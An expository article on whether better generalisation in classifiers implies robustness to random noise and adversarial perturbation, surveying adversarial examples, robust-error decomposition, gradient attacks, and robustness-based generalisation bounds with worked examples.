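# Does better generalisation imply robustness to noise and adversarial perturbation?

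## The claim and the quantities it relates

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as the name of an object to a photograph. In supervised machine learning, an algorithm builds the classifier from a training set of labelled examples. The classifier is useful only if it generalises, meaning that it also works on inputs outside the training set. Ideally it is also robust, meaning that it keeps giving the right label when the input is slightly disturbed, whether by a noisy camera sensor or by a person trying to cause a mistake. One might expect better generalisation to bring robustness with it. A slightly blurred photograph of a cat is also a new photograph of a cat, so a model that copes better with new photographs should cope better with blurred ones too.

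Whether better generalisation implies robustness depends on how the two terms are defined. "Better generalisation" can mean a smaller gap between performance on training data and on new data, or fewer mistakes on new data. "Robustness" can mean accuracy under random noise, or accuracy under the worst perturbation of a given size. Combining these definitions gives four claims, and proving or disproving one often doesn't settle the others.

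### The discovery of adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that small changes to an image can make a network that recognises objects well give the wrong label. This overturned the expectation, which they stated plainly, that such a network should withstand small changes because they do not alter what the image shows. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong label, using a standard optimisation routine that kept every pixel within its valid range. The search succeeded for every image they tried, on networks for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and on AlexNet, then a leading network for photographs. The altered images, which they named adversarial examples, looked almost identical to the originals.

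One of their small digit networks misclassified 2% of undisturbed test images. Adding Gaussian noise, an independent normally distributed amount for each pixel, raised this to 2.2% at a standard deviation of 0.06, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Adversarial changes, chosen to fool the network, raised it to 100% at nearly the same average size, 0.062. The effect was not limited to one training run. The same adversarial changes, enlarged to 0.1, also fooled a network trained on entirely different images 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size.

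Later researchers disagreed about the direction of the link. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, compared eight photograph classifiers with error rates from 43% down to 25% and found that the more accurate ones generally took larger perturbations to fool. But their attacks moved each image along a single computed direction, so a smaller perturbation in another direction might also have worked. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that accuracy and robustness conflict in a simple setting. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, kept the network design fixed and found that adding training data improved generalisation without worsening robustness. Some of this disagreement comes from comparing different quantities.

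### A smaller gap or fewer mistakes

Suppose labelled examples (x, y) come from a fixed probability distribution, where x is a list of d numbers and y is its correct label. The test error of a classifier f is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example:

Err(f) = P[f(x) ≠ y].

Training uses only n examples from the distribution, and a loss function ℓ that scores how bad each prediction is. The generalisation gap is the expected loss on fresh data minus the average loss on the training data:

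Gap(f) = E[ℓ(f; x, y)] − (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f; xᵢ, yᵢ).

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the generalisation gap is test error minus training error. Much of learning theory bounds this gap. *Robustness and Generalization* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) bounds it for algorithms whose loss varies little between nearby points. A classifier with a small gap is accurate only if its training error is also small.

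The answer depends on this distinction even in the original data. For each of six classifiers of digits, Szegedy and colleagues reported training error, test error and the average change per pixel needed to reduce accuracy on the training images to zero. Weight decay, in the first three rows, is a penalty on large weights.

| Classifier | Training error | Test error | Gap (points) | Change needed |
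|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, light weight decay | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.7 | 0.062 |
| Linear, moderate weight decay | 10% | 9.4% | −0.6 | 0.10 |
| Linear, extreme weight decay | 21.2% | 20% | −1.2 | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0% | 1.64% | 1.64 | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0% | 1.54% | 1.54 | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.57% | 1.9% | 1.33 | 0.086 |

The results support the claim if generalisation is measured by the generalisation gap, since the classifier with the smallest gap is the hardest to fool and the one with the largest gap is the easiest. But the hardest to fool is also the least accurate by a wide margin, so the results count against the claim if generalisation is measured by test error. Six models on one dataset are not enough to settle the question, and the weight penalty probably explains much of the pattern. Small weights make a model's output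 change slowly as the input changes, and they also stop the model from fitting the training set closely.

### Random and worst-case disturbance

Corruption robustness is accuracy averaged over random disturbances. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, write it as

E over c of P[f(c(x)) = y],

where c is a corruption picked at random from some collection. Their ImageNet-C benchmark has 15 kinds, including blur, fog, snow and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. For Gaussian noise, c adds to each coordinate an independent normal amount with standard deviation σ.

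Robust error replaces the average with the worst case. It is the probability that at least one point within distance ε of the input receives a wrong label:

Rob(f, ε) = P[some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ y].

Adversarial robustness is 1 − Rob(f, ε). Interpreting the radius ε requires knowing how distance is measured. The ℓ2 distance is straight-line distance, while the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single coordinate. A small colour image from CIFAR-10, a common test dataset, has d = 3,072 coordinates. Shifting each coordinate by 8/255 moves the image 0.031 in ℓ∞ distance but 1.74 in ℓ2 distance.

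Some papers also define the worst case differently. Hendrycks and Dietterich define adversarial robustness as the lowest accuracy that a single perturbation can produce when added to every input. Robust error allows a different perturbation for each input, which makes the attack at least as strong.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, describe both kinds of robustness in terms of the error set, the set of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Corruption robustness depends on how much of the noise distribution falls inside that set, and adversarial robustness depends on the distance from an input to the nearest point in it. An error set can have very little volume and still come close to almost every image, but Ford and colleagues argue that for Gaussian noise the error rate and the distance to the nearest error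 are related. Both definitions assume that the perturbation doesn't change the correct label, which is reasonable for imperceptible changes but doubtful for large ones.

Training affects the two kinds of robustness differently. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, trained 229 models on seven datasets and measured accuracy both at random points near each input and at the worst point an attack could find. Training on worst-case perturbations improved both measures but reduced accuracy on unperturbed inputs and widened the generalisation gap. Methods aimed at random perturbations kept more of that accuracy and had smaller gaps, but resisted attacks less well. High accuracy under random perturbation is therefore poor evidence of high accuracy under attack.

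### Test error plus boundary error

There are exactly two ways for an input to have an error within distance ε. Either the classifier gets the input itself wrong, or it gets the input right and some nearby point wrong. These cases cannot both hold, so their probabilities add up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, state the result as

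Rob(f, ε) = Err(f) + Bdy(f, ε),

where the boundary error Bdy(f, ε) is the probability that f labels x correctly but mislabels some point within ε of it.

One part of the claim is therefore true by definition. Robust error cannot be lower than test error, and reducing test error reduces the first term. But suppose that better training corrects the model's prediction for one image and leaves a misclassified input within ε of it. That image's probability moves from the first term, test error, to the second, boundary error, and robust error does not change. How test error affects boundary error remains open.

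The decomposition by itself allows a classifier to have a test error of 0 and a robust error of 1. In an example from the same paper, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the true label flips every ε. The best possible classifier makes no test errors, but every input has a flip within the perturbation radius, so its boundary error and robust error are both 1. The example is artificial because the true label also changes within that radius, so a perturbed input may really belong to the other class.

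The opposite extreme is a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs "positive". On data with equal numbers of both classes, its training and test errors are both 1/2, so its generalisation gap is zero. No perturbation changes its output, so its boundary error is also zero and its robust error is 1/2, which is lower than the perfect classifier's robust error in the striped example. A classifier can therefore have a small gap and be completely insensitive to its input without predicting better than chance, so we can't infer accuracy from an argument that connects only those two properties.

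Subtracting test error from both sides of the decomposition shows that boundary error equals the drop from clean accuracy (accuracy on undisturbed inputs) to robust accuracy. This drop is easy to confuse with the robust generalisation gap, which is robust error on fresh data minus robust error on the training data:

RobGap(f, ε) = Rob(f, ε) − (share of training examples with an error within ε).

The drop in test accuracy under attack can differ from the robust generalisation gap, which is the difference between training and test accuracy under attack. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified essentially the whole training set correctly even under attack. On test images it scored 87% without an attack and 47% with one, so the drop was 40 points and the robust generalisation gap about 50.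 The ordinary digit networks of Szegedy and colleagues fail on all training and test images at a radius large enough to include every perturbation found, so their robust generalisation gap is zero while their drop is about 98 points.

The word "gap" can also refer to a difference between two models. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) studies a "cross generalization gap", the difference in test loss between a robust model and a standard one. *VanillaBench* (2026) measures how much clean accuracy robust models lose. On CIFAR-10, the robust models it covers score 82–94% on clean images and 27–64% under ℓ∞ attacks that change each pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 intensity levels. An ordinary reference model scores 99.44% on clean images.

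### Attacks, margins and measures of complexity

Nobody can check every point within ε of an image, so researchers estimate robust error by searching for mistakes. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a fast attack that takes one step, shifting each coordinate by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α,

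x(t+1) = Π[x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ)],

where Π returns the point to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. When PGD finds a mistake, the mistake exists. When it finds none, there may still be one, so robust accuracy measured in this way is an upper limit on the true figure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. That makes it less likely that the search routinely misses much worse points, though isolated ones could remain.

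The same search drives adversarial training, which chooses the model's parameters θ to minimise the expected worst-case loss:

min over θ of E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y)].

In practice, the algorithm attacks each batch of training examples with PGD and then updates the model on the perturbed versions.

Guaranteeing robustness requires a limit on how fast the model's output can change. Let g(x) be the score whose sign gives a two-class model's label. The Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′. The score must change by at least |g(x)| for the label to flip, so no flip can occur within a distance of |g(x)|/L. The score margin is |g(x)|, and the input margin is the distance from x to the nearest flip. A model can have a large score margin and a tiny input margin if L is large. Szegedy and colleagues bounded L for AlexNet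 by calculating a constant for each layer, because the product of these constants is an upper bound on L. A small product would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist. Sensitivity near the data may matter more than this global worst case. Novak and Bahri (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, surveyed thousands of networks and found that lower local sensitivity correlated well with better generalisation.

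Theorems about the generalisation gap also need a measure of how flexible a class of models is, because a class that can fit anything can fit the training set by luck. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines dividing a plane it is three. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can match coin flips on the sample z₁, …, zₙ:

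E[sup over g in the class of (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ g(zᵢ)],

where each ξᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, apply it to worst-case losses in order to relate a model's Lipschitz constant to its robust generalisation gap, a connection that earlier theorists had singled out as an open problem.

The covering number of a set is the smallest number of balls of radius η needed to cover it. For a solid region in d dimensions, it grows roughly as (1/η)ᵈ, so halving the radius multiplies the number of balls by about 2ᵈ. Xu and Mannor use such a cover to divide the input space into small cells. If a classifier's input margin is large enough, its output is the same throughout any cell that contains a training example.

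## How insensitivity to perturbation bounds the generalisation gap

The best established link between the two properties is that robustness can lead to good generalisation. Suppose that a new example is near a training example with the same label, and that the model's loss barely changes between the two points. The loss on the new example is then close to the loss on the training example. If most new examples have such a neighbour, the average loss on new data must be close to the average training loss, so the generalisation gap is small. The argument is weak in spaces with many dimensions, because most new examples there are far from every training example.

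### Noise in training as a penalty on slope

By the early 1990s, experiments had shown that adding random noise to the inputs during training could improve a neural network's performance on new data. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that the noise acts as a penalty on steep functions. Let g(x) be the network's output, t the target value, and ξ a noise vector whose coordinates are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For small noise, a Taylor expansion gives

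g(x + ξ) ≈ g(x) + ξ·∇g(x) + ½ ξᵀH(x)ξ,

where ∇g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Put this into the squared error and average over the noise. Terms with a single factor of ξ vanish because the noise has mean zero, which leaves

E[(g(x + ξ) − t)²] ≈ (g(x) − t)² + σ²‖∇g(x)‖² + σ²(g(x) − t) Σᵢ ∂²g/∂xᵢ².

(Bishop prints the last term with an extra factor of one half, which makes no difference because the term drops out.) The last term can be negative without limit, so it would make a poor penalty. But the function that minimises the squared error is the average target at each x, and small noise moves that minimiser only by an amount of order σ². Near the minimum, g(x) − t therefore averages to something of order σ², and the whole term is of order σ⁴. To order σ², training on noisy inputs is the same as training on clean inputs and minimising

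E[(g(x) − t)²] + σ² E‖∇g(x)‖².

The equivalence holds for small noise, a large dataset and a network flexible enough to represent the average target. It relates two training objectives but does not bound the generalisation gap. It does suggest why noise helps, since penalising steepness discourages the network from bending sharply to pass through each training point.

### Support vector machines and worst-case disturbance

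A similar equivalence holds exactly, and for worst-case disturbances, for linear support vector machines. A linear support vector machine labels x by the sign of w·x + b. Its training loss on an example with label y, which is +1 or −1, is the hinge loss, max(1 − y(w·x + b), 0). This loss is positive whenever the example lies on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. Training minimises the total hinge loss plus a penalty on the length of w, which is usually included to limit the complexity of the classifier.

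Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that the penalty also has a meaning in terms of robustness. If no linear boundary separates the training data perfectly, then for every w and b

max over Σᵢ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c of Σᵢ hinge(xᵢ − δᵢ) = c‖w‖ + Σᵢ hinge(xᵢ).

Moving an example by δᵢ raises its hinge loss by at most ‖w‖·‖δᵢ‖, so the left side cannot exceed the right. Because the data are not separable, at least one example lies on the wrong side of the boundary. Moving that example a distance c directly away from the boundary raises its loss by exactly c‖w‖, which makes the two sides equal. Minimising the penalised loss is therefore the same as minimising the loss under the worst disturbance of total size c.

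All n training examples share this budget, whereas robust error gives each input its own budget of ε. An adversary who could move every example by c could raise the total loss by up to nc‖w‖, but Xu and colleagues consider that assumption too pessimistic when the disturbance is more like noise than an attack. An ordinary support vector machine is therefore robust to a limited total disturbance, but the theorem does not guarantee that it resists an attack on every input.

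They then used the equivalence to prove that support vector machines generalise, by treating the test set as a disturbed copy of the training set. They divided the input space into small cells and, where possible, paired each test example with a training example that has the same label and lies in the same cell. The share of unpaired test examples shrinks to zero as n grows. For the paired examples, moving from the training point to the test point is a disturbance of at most c, so it raises the average loss by at most c‖w‖. Test error is therefore at most the average training hinge loss plus c‖w‖ plus a term that vanishes as n grows.

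Xu and colleagues conclude that robustness is the reason these classifiers generalise, but their proof shows only that robustness is enough to explain it. Older proofs also show that the classifiers generalise, by treating ‖w‖ as a limit on complexity, and neither explanation is mathematically more fundamental.

### Algorithmic robustness

Xu and Mannor kept the pairing argument and removed the support vector machine. They call a learning algorithm (K, τ)-robust if someone can divide the space of labelled examples into K cells, before seeing any data, so that the following holds after training. Whenever a training example s and any other possible example z share a cell,

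|ℓ(s) − ℓ(z)| ≤ τ.

The tolerance τ may depend on the training set, but the cells may not. If the loss never exceeds M, their Theorem 3 states that with probability at least 1 − q over the choice of n independent training examples,

|expected loss − training loss| ≤ τ + M √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/q)) / n).

The proof compares the two losses cell by cell. Let pᵢ be the probability that a fresh example falls in cell i, and Nᵢ the number of training examples there. Let aᵢ be the average loss over fresh examples in the cell and âᵢ the average over its training examples. The expected loss is Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ and the training loss is Σᵢ (Nᵢ/n)âᵢ, so their difference is

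Σᵢ (Nᵢ/n)(aᵢ − âᵢ) + Σᵢ (pᵢ − Nᵢ/n)aᵢ.

The sum on the left measures disagreement within cells. Robustness makes each aᵢ − âᵢ at most τ in size in every cell that contains a training example, and the weights Nᵢ/n add up to 1, so this sum is at most τ. The sum on the right measures the sampling error from cells receiving more or fewer training examples than their expected share, and it is at most M Σᵢ|pᵢ − Nᵢ/n|.

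It remains to show that cell frequencies are close to cell probabilities. A standard result, the Bretagnolle–Huber–Carol inequality, gives

P[Σᵢ|pᵢ − Nᵢ/n| ≥ λ] ≤ 2ᴷ exp(−nλ²/2).

The factor 2ᴷ arises because the total discrepancy is twice the largest error in the frequency of any group of cells, and K cells form 2ᴷ groups. For one group, the chance of an error of at least λ/2 is at most exp(−nλ²/2), and summing this bound over all the groups gives the inequality. Setting the right side equal to q and solving for λ produces the square root in the theorem.

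The proof depends on the learning algorithm only through τ. It does not involve the number of parameters or the set of models the algorithm could have chosen.

Algorithmic robustness does not guarantee adversarial robustness. One of Xu and Mannor's examples is majority voting, which divides the input space into fixed cells and gives each cell the most common label among its training examples. The loss is constant for each label within a cell, so τ = 0. But the predicted label can change at the border between two cells, so a training example just inside the border can have an adversarial example just outside it. The definition allows this because it only constrains the loss within each cell.

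### How many examples the bound needs

If the classifier has an input margin of γ, meaning that its output is constant within distance γ of every training input, we can obtain the cells by cutting the input space into pieces less than γ across and splitting each piece by label. A training example and a new example in the same cell then have the same true label and get the same prediction, so their losses are equal and τ = 0.

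No margin is needed if the loss is Lipschitz. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, cells of diameter γ give τ = Lγ. Xu and Mannor apply this to a neural network with D layers. If the activation function has slope at most β, and the absolute weights entering each unit add up to at most α, then τ = (αβ)ᴰγ. This τ does not depend on the number of units in a layer, but it grows exponentially with depth when αβ is above 1.

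The cost lies in K. Take inputs in the unit cube with d coordinates, two classes, a loss of at most 1 and 95% confidence. Suppose that the classifier has an ℓ∞ margin of 0.1, so that its output stays the same when every coordinate of a training input moves by less than 0.1. Cutting each coordinate into ten intervals gives 10ᵈ pieces, and splitting them by label gives K = 2·10ᵈ. With d = 2 and n = 100,000,

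√((2·200·ln 2 + 2 ln 20) / 100,000) ≈ 0.053,

so test error is within about 5 points of training error. The table shows what happens in higher dimensions.

| Input dimension d | Cells K | Examples for a bound below 1 | Examples for a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | about 280 | about 28,000 |
| 5 | 200,000 | about 280,000 | about 28 million |
| 10 | 20 billion | about 28 billion | about 2.8 trillion |

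A gap between two error rates can never exceed 1, so the theorem's bound is uninformative at d = 10 until n passes about 28 billion, and the handwritten digits in MNIST have a much larger d of 784.

The Lipschitz version has the same problem. Smaller cells reduce Lγ but increase K in proportion to (1/γ)ᵈ. With the best choice of γ, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d + 2)), so when d = 10, halving the bound takes 4,096 times as much data.

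Xu and Mannor relax two of the theorem's requirements. The first is that K be chosen in advance, which is impossible in practice because K depends on the margin, and the margin is known only after training. A version of the theorem that holds for all K at once removes this requirement and adds a small logarithmic term to the bound. The second is that every training example satisfy the tolerance, which fails when some examples lie close to the classifier's boundary. If only n̂ of the n examples satisfy it, the bound rises by at most M(n − n̂)/n. In the two-dimensional example, the bound would rise from about 0.053 to 0.103 if 5% of training inputs had too small a margin.

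Neither change helps with photographs. The CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues resisted attack on essentially the whole training set, so it had the kind of margin the theorem requires. But cells 8/255 wide, a common attack size, would divide its input space into about 32 to the power 3,072 pieces, and there are only 50,000 training images. The network's ordinary accuracy was still about 13 points lower on test images than on training images, because few test images lie that close to any training image. The theorem is useful only if the margin is comparable to the distance between a typical test example and its nearest training example, which is far larger than an imperceptible perturbation.

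### Counting only the occupied cells

Xu and Mannor left weakening the dependence on K as an open problem. One published improvement to the underlying inequality was wrong, and the researchers who refuted it showed that √K is unavoidable for the worst possible distribution.

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, got round this by using information from the sample. Real data are unlikely to spread evenly over all K cells. Let T be the number of cells that contain at least one training example, and let M now be the largest loss of the trained model alone. With probability at least 1 − q,

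expected loss ≤ training loss + τ + M[(√2 + 1)√(T ln(2K/q)/n) + 2T ln(2K/q)/n].

K now appears only inside a logarithm. The difficult part of the proof is bounding the total probability of the empty cells, which could be large. Bounding each cell separately would bring √K back. Instead, the proof uses the fact that the training frequencies of the occupied cells add up to 1. If the true probabilities of those cells add up to at least 1 − c, the empty cells together hold at most c.

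T can be small even when K is enormous. If the cell probabilities, sorted from largest to smallest, fall at least exponentially, T grows only like the logarithm of n and does not depend on K. In the ten-dimensional example above, if the data occupy 200 of the 20 billion cells, the new bound is about 0.67 for n = 100,000 and 0.19 for n = 1,000,000. The original theorem required 28 billion examples to rule out anything.

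On seven image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, Kawaguchi and colleagues found that T was far smaller than K when they divided each pixel's range into ten intervals. This comparison makes the new bound look better than it is, because T can never exceed n and K is astronomically large. The bound is small only if T ln K is small compared with n. For 60,000 MNIST digits, ln K is about 1,800, so the bound falls below 1 only if the images occupy at most three cells, and images of ten different digits occupy many more.

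To reduce K, they also projected the images onto a few random directions and partitioned the projected space. This left K = 100 cells, of which the roughly 60,000 training images occupied fewer than 30. With 30 occupied cells, a loss of at most 1 and 95% confidence, the new formula gives a sampling term of 0.16 and the original gives 0.05. The constants therefore make the new bound looser here, although they describe it as much tighter in this case too. The original term is smaller unless the data occupy only one or two cells. The refinement helps when K is huge and the data are concentrated, but not when the partition is already coarse.

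Coarse cells also make it harder to keep τ small. A cell of the projected space contains every image with similar projected values, however different the images look, and τ is small only if the loss is nearly constant over all of them. With a loss of 0 or 1, a single mistake in an otherwise correct cell makes τ = 1.

### Tolerances for each cell

That last problem affects even the best possible classifier. Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, considered classes that overlap in some region of the input space, where both labels occur and no classifier is always right. Any division of that region into finitely many cells leaves at least one cell with both right and wrong predictions. Under the original definition τ is then 1, and the bounds of Xu and Mannor and of Kawaguchi and colleagues stay above 1 however large n becomes. This happens even if the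 overlap is so rare that the classifier's true error is close to zero.

The cause is that τ is a maximum over the whole space. Than and colleagues replaced it with a weighted average,

expected loss ≤ training loss + Σᵢ (Nᵢ/n)τᵢ + sampling term,

where τᵢ is the largest difference in loss between a training example in cell i and any other point of that cell. The sampling term is the same as in Kawaguchi and colleagues' theorem. A cell with mixed predictions now costs only its share of the data. A further version replaces the largest difference in each cell with the average difference. A last one drops the training loss and the tolerances, and uses only the average fresh loss in each occupied cell.

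They computed all of these for 20 published ImageNet classifiers, which had learned from 1.28 million photographs. They divided the input space into 10,000 cells centred on randomly chosen validation images, and used the 50,000 validation images to estimate the quantities in each cell. Three of the models show the pattern:

| Classifier | Test error | One tolerance for all cells | Worst difference per cell | Average difference per cell | Average loss per cell |
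|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 V1 | 0.302 | 1.527 | 1.527 | 0.917 | 0.625 |
| ResNet50 V2 | 0.191 | 1.379 | 1.377 | 0.633 | 0.491 |
| SwinTransformer B V2 | 0.159 | 1.345 | 1.342 | 0.551 | 0.444 |

Allowing each cell its own worst-case tolerance hardly changed the bound, which stayed above 1 for all 20 models. Using the average difference between examples in the same cell brought it below 1 for all of them. So on realistic networks, informative bounds came from small average differences within cells, because none of these models was robust enough in the worst case.

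The last column gives the tightest bound, but it is little help in judging robustness because it has no term for how much the loss varies. It is essentially the validation error with the cells reweighted, so without the sampling term it gives 0.310 for ResNet18 and 0.163 for the SwinTransformer, almost exactly their test errors.

### Lipschitz constants and score margins

Bounds based on partitioning the input space are loose because the partition ignores how the classifier works. Bounds based on the network's layers don't require counting cells, and they depend on the same ratio that guarantees robustness around a single input.

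For a network with a score for each class, let m(x) be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, and let L be a Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of scores. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that no perturbation with ℓ2 length below

r(x) = m(x) / (√2 · L)

can change a correct prediction. The factor √2 appears because a change of length a in the score vector can shift the difference between two scores by up to √2·a.

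Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, had already shown that L divided by the margin also controls generalisation. Let L be the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants and B the root-mean-square length of the training inputs. With probability at least 1 − q, every network and every score margin γ satisfy

test error ≤ (share of training examples with m(x) ≤ γ) + Õ(B·C·L/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/q)/n)).

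Here C measures how far the weight matrices are from fixed reference matrices, relative to their own size, and Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. A training example with score margin γ has the guaranteed radius r = γ/(√2·L), so the main term is proportional to B·C/(r√n). If C stays the same, doubling the guaranteed radius around the training examples halves this term. The bound depends on the input dimension d only through a logarithm and the length B, so it does not require the number of examples to grow exponentially with d.

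Bartlett and colleagues tested whether the ratio behaves as the theorem suggests. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with random labels, which the network can fit but not generalise from. The difference between test and training error closely followed the Lipschitz constant across training, though the constant kept growing after the difference had levelled off. Dividing the constant by the margin removed this growth. The raw score margins looked similar for true and random labels, but after they were divided by the complexity term, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. This evidence is a correlation on one architecture, and it concerns the shape of the bound, not its value. Than and colleagues note that the weight norms in bounds of this family are often huge for practical networks.

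The same ratio can serve as a training target. Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2·c·L to every wrong class's score during training, so an example counts as correctly classified only if its guaranteed radius is at least c. For very large c, the best solution is a constant function, which is robust but can't distinguish between classes.

### Insensitivity in some directions

A Lipschitz constant describes the most sensitive direction, but a new example can differ from a training example in any direction. *Neural Expansion* (2026) measures stability one direction at a time. Its generalisation interval is the distance from an input, along a chosen direction, to the point where the predicted class changes. The shortest interval over all directions is the ordinary input margin.

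The interval depends on the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the input. If the scores differ from their linear approximation by less than ρ, the interval along a unit direction u is at least

(m(x) − ρ) / ‖Ju‖₁.

When Ju is small, the network can be stable over a long distance along u even if it is fragile in another direction. Trained networks commonly have such stable directions. The scores are a linear function of the last hidden layer, so they cannot change in a direction that leaves that layer unchanged. The singular values of that layer's Jacobian measure its sensitivity along perpendicular input directions. In one CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 input dimensions, only 10 to 15 of these values were clearly above zero. The unlimited stability that the formula suggests as Ju goes to zero requires the approximation to hold along the whole interval, and no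 bound on ρ ensures this at arbitrary distances for a network that curves.

Ordinary training affects a network's stability differently in different directions. In a digit network, the average interval along the singular directions of the last hidden layer's Jacobian rose from about 7 after one pass through the data to 11.5 after 50. Intervals grew in the insensitive directions but shrank in the most sensitive ones. A network can therefore become more stable on average while its smallest margin shrinks, which would let accuracy improve without any gain in adversarial robustness.

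To test whether longer intervals cause better generalisation, the experimenters added a second loss on perturbed training inputs. Rewarding correct answers on these inputs raised test accuracy from 87.4% to 89.0% on MNIST and from 85.3% to 86.4% on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Rewarding confident wrong answers lowered it to 75.2% and 77.9%. The drop is weak evidence for the theory, because that loss trains the network to give wrong labels to inputs that resemble test images. The gains are more informative, but they are small, come from three runs each, and could equally reflect the benefit of training on more varied inputs. The theory that longer intervals lead to lower error also assumes that the network never returns to the original class beyond the end of an interval.

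### Why the bounds do not work in reverse

All of these theorems give an upper bound on the generalisation gap that grows with sensitivity. Low sensitivity therefore guarantees a small gap. The converse does not follow, because a model with high sensitivity may still have a gap far below its bound.

Consider inputs with two coordinates. The first is uniform between 0 and 1, the second always equals ½, and the label is positive when x₁ > ½. Let the classifier use the sign of

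g(x) = (x₁ − ½) + A(x₂ − ½).

The term with A is zero on every example that can occur, so training error, test error and the generalisation gap are all zero for any A. With A = 1,000, the Lipschitz constant is about 1,000, and moving x₂ by just over 0.0005 can flip the prediction for any input. Increasing A increases both the fragility and the Lipschitz-margin bound without limit but does not change the gap.

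A large value of the bound doesn't prove fragility either. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the sources of slack in an ordinary network. The product of layer constants overstated the network's overall Lipschitz constant by a factor of about 40. Using the overall constant instead of the local one near each input added another factor of 1.13, and the smallest perturbation an attack found was 1.82 times what the local constant suggested. Together, these factors mean the attack needed a perturbation about 80 times the guaranteed radius. The constants were estimated from the steepest gradients found, so the split between the factors is approximate.

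If the measured gap exceeds what the theorem allows for a robust model, the model cannot be robust in the required sense. A small gap, however, does not rule out sensitivity to perturbation. In the two-dimensional example with 100,000 training points, a gap of 0.20 would show, with 95% confidence, that at least about 15% of the training inputs have a margin below 0.1.

The classifier with A = 1,000 also shows that generalisation needs insensitivity only to changes between points that the distribution produces. Its loss is constant across those points, and it is sensitive only to a change that never occurs in the data. This is why Xu and Mannor's weak robustness, which compares average losses only on samples from the distribution, is equivalent to generalisation.

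## What generalisation implies in return

Xu and Mannor also proved that a learning algorithm generalises if and only if it is weakly robust (Theorem 18), and they concluded that learning algorithms need robustness to work. Weak robustness concerns only what happens when the whole training sample is replaced with a fresh sample from the same distribution, so the theorem does not prove that any model that generalises must resist perturbation.

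### The theorem and its proof

Let s₁, s₂, … be an endless sequence of training examples, and let fₙ be the classifier that the algorithm learns from the first n of them. Write avg(fₙ, t) for the average loss of fₙ on a sample t of n examples. The algorithm generalises on this sequence if

lim sup { E[ℓ(fₙ; z)] − avg(fₙ, s) } ≤ 0,

where z is a fresh example. This means that for any τ > 0, the generalisation gap stays below τ once n is large enough. The algorithm is weakly robust on the sequence if there are sets Dₙ, each containing samples of n examples, such that a fresh sample falls in Dₙ with probability tending to 1 and

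lim sup { max over ŝ in Dₙ of avg(fₙ, ŝ) − avg(fₙ, s) } ≤ 0.

In the 2012 journal version, Xu and Mannor put absolute values around both differences, so doing much better on fresh data than on training data also counts as a failure to generalise. The equivalence holds with or without the absolute values.

To prove that weak robustness implies generalisation, we choose n large enough that a fresh sample misses Dₙ with probability at most q, and that every sample in Dₙ has an average loss at most τ above the training loss. The expected loss on one fresh example equals the expected average loss on a fresh sample. Samples outside Dₙ add at most qM to that expectation, where M is the largest possible loss, and samples inside Dₙ have an average loss of at most the training loss plus τ. The expected loss therefore exceeds the training loss by at most qM + τ, which we can make as small as we like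 by choosing small q and τ.

Xu and Mannor argue the converse by contradiction. If weak robustness fails, there are fixed positive numbers τ and q such that, for infinitely many n, a fresh sample's average loss exceeds the training loss by at least τ with probability at least q. That average is close to the expected loss when n is large, by Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its mean. The expected loss therefore exceeds the training loss by at least τ/2 for infinitely many n, so the algorithm does not generalise.

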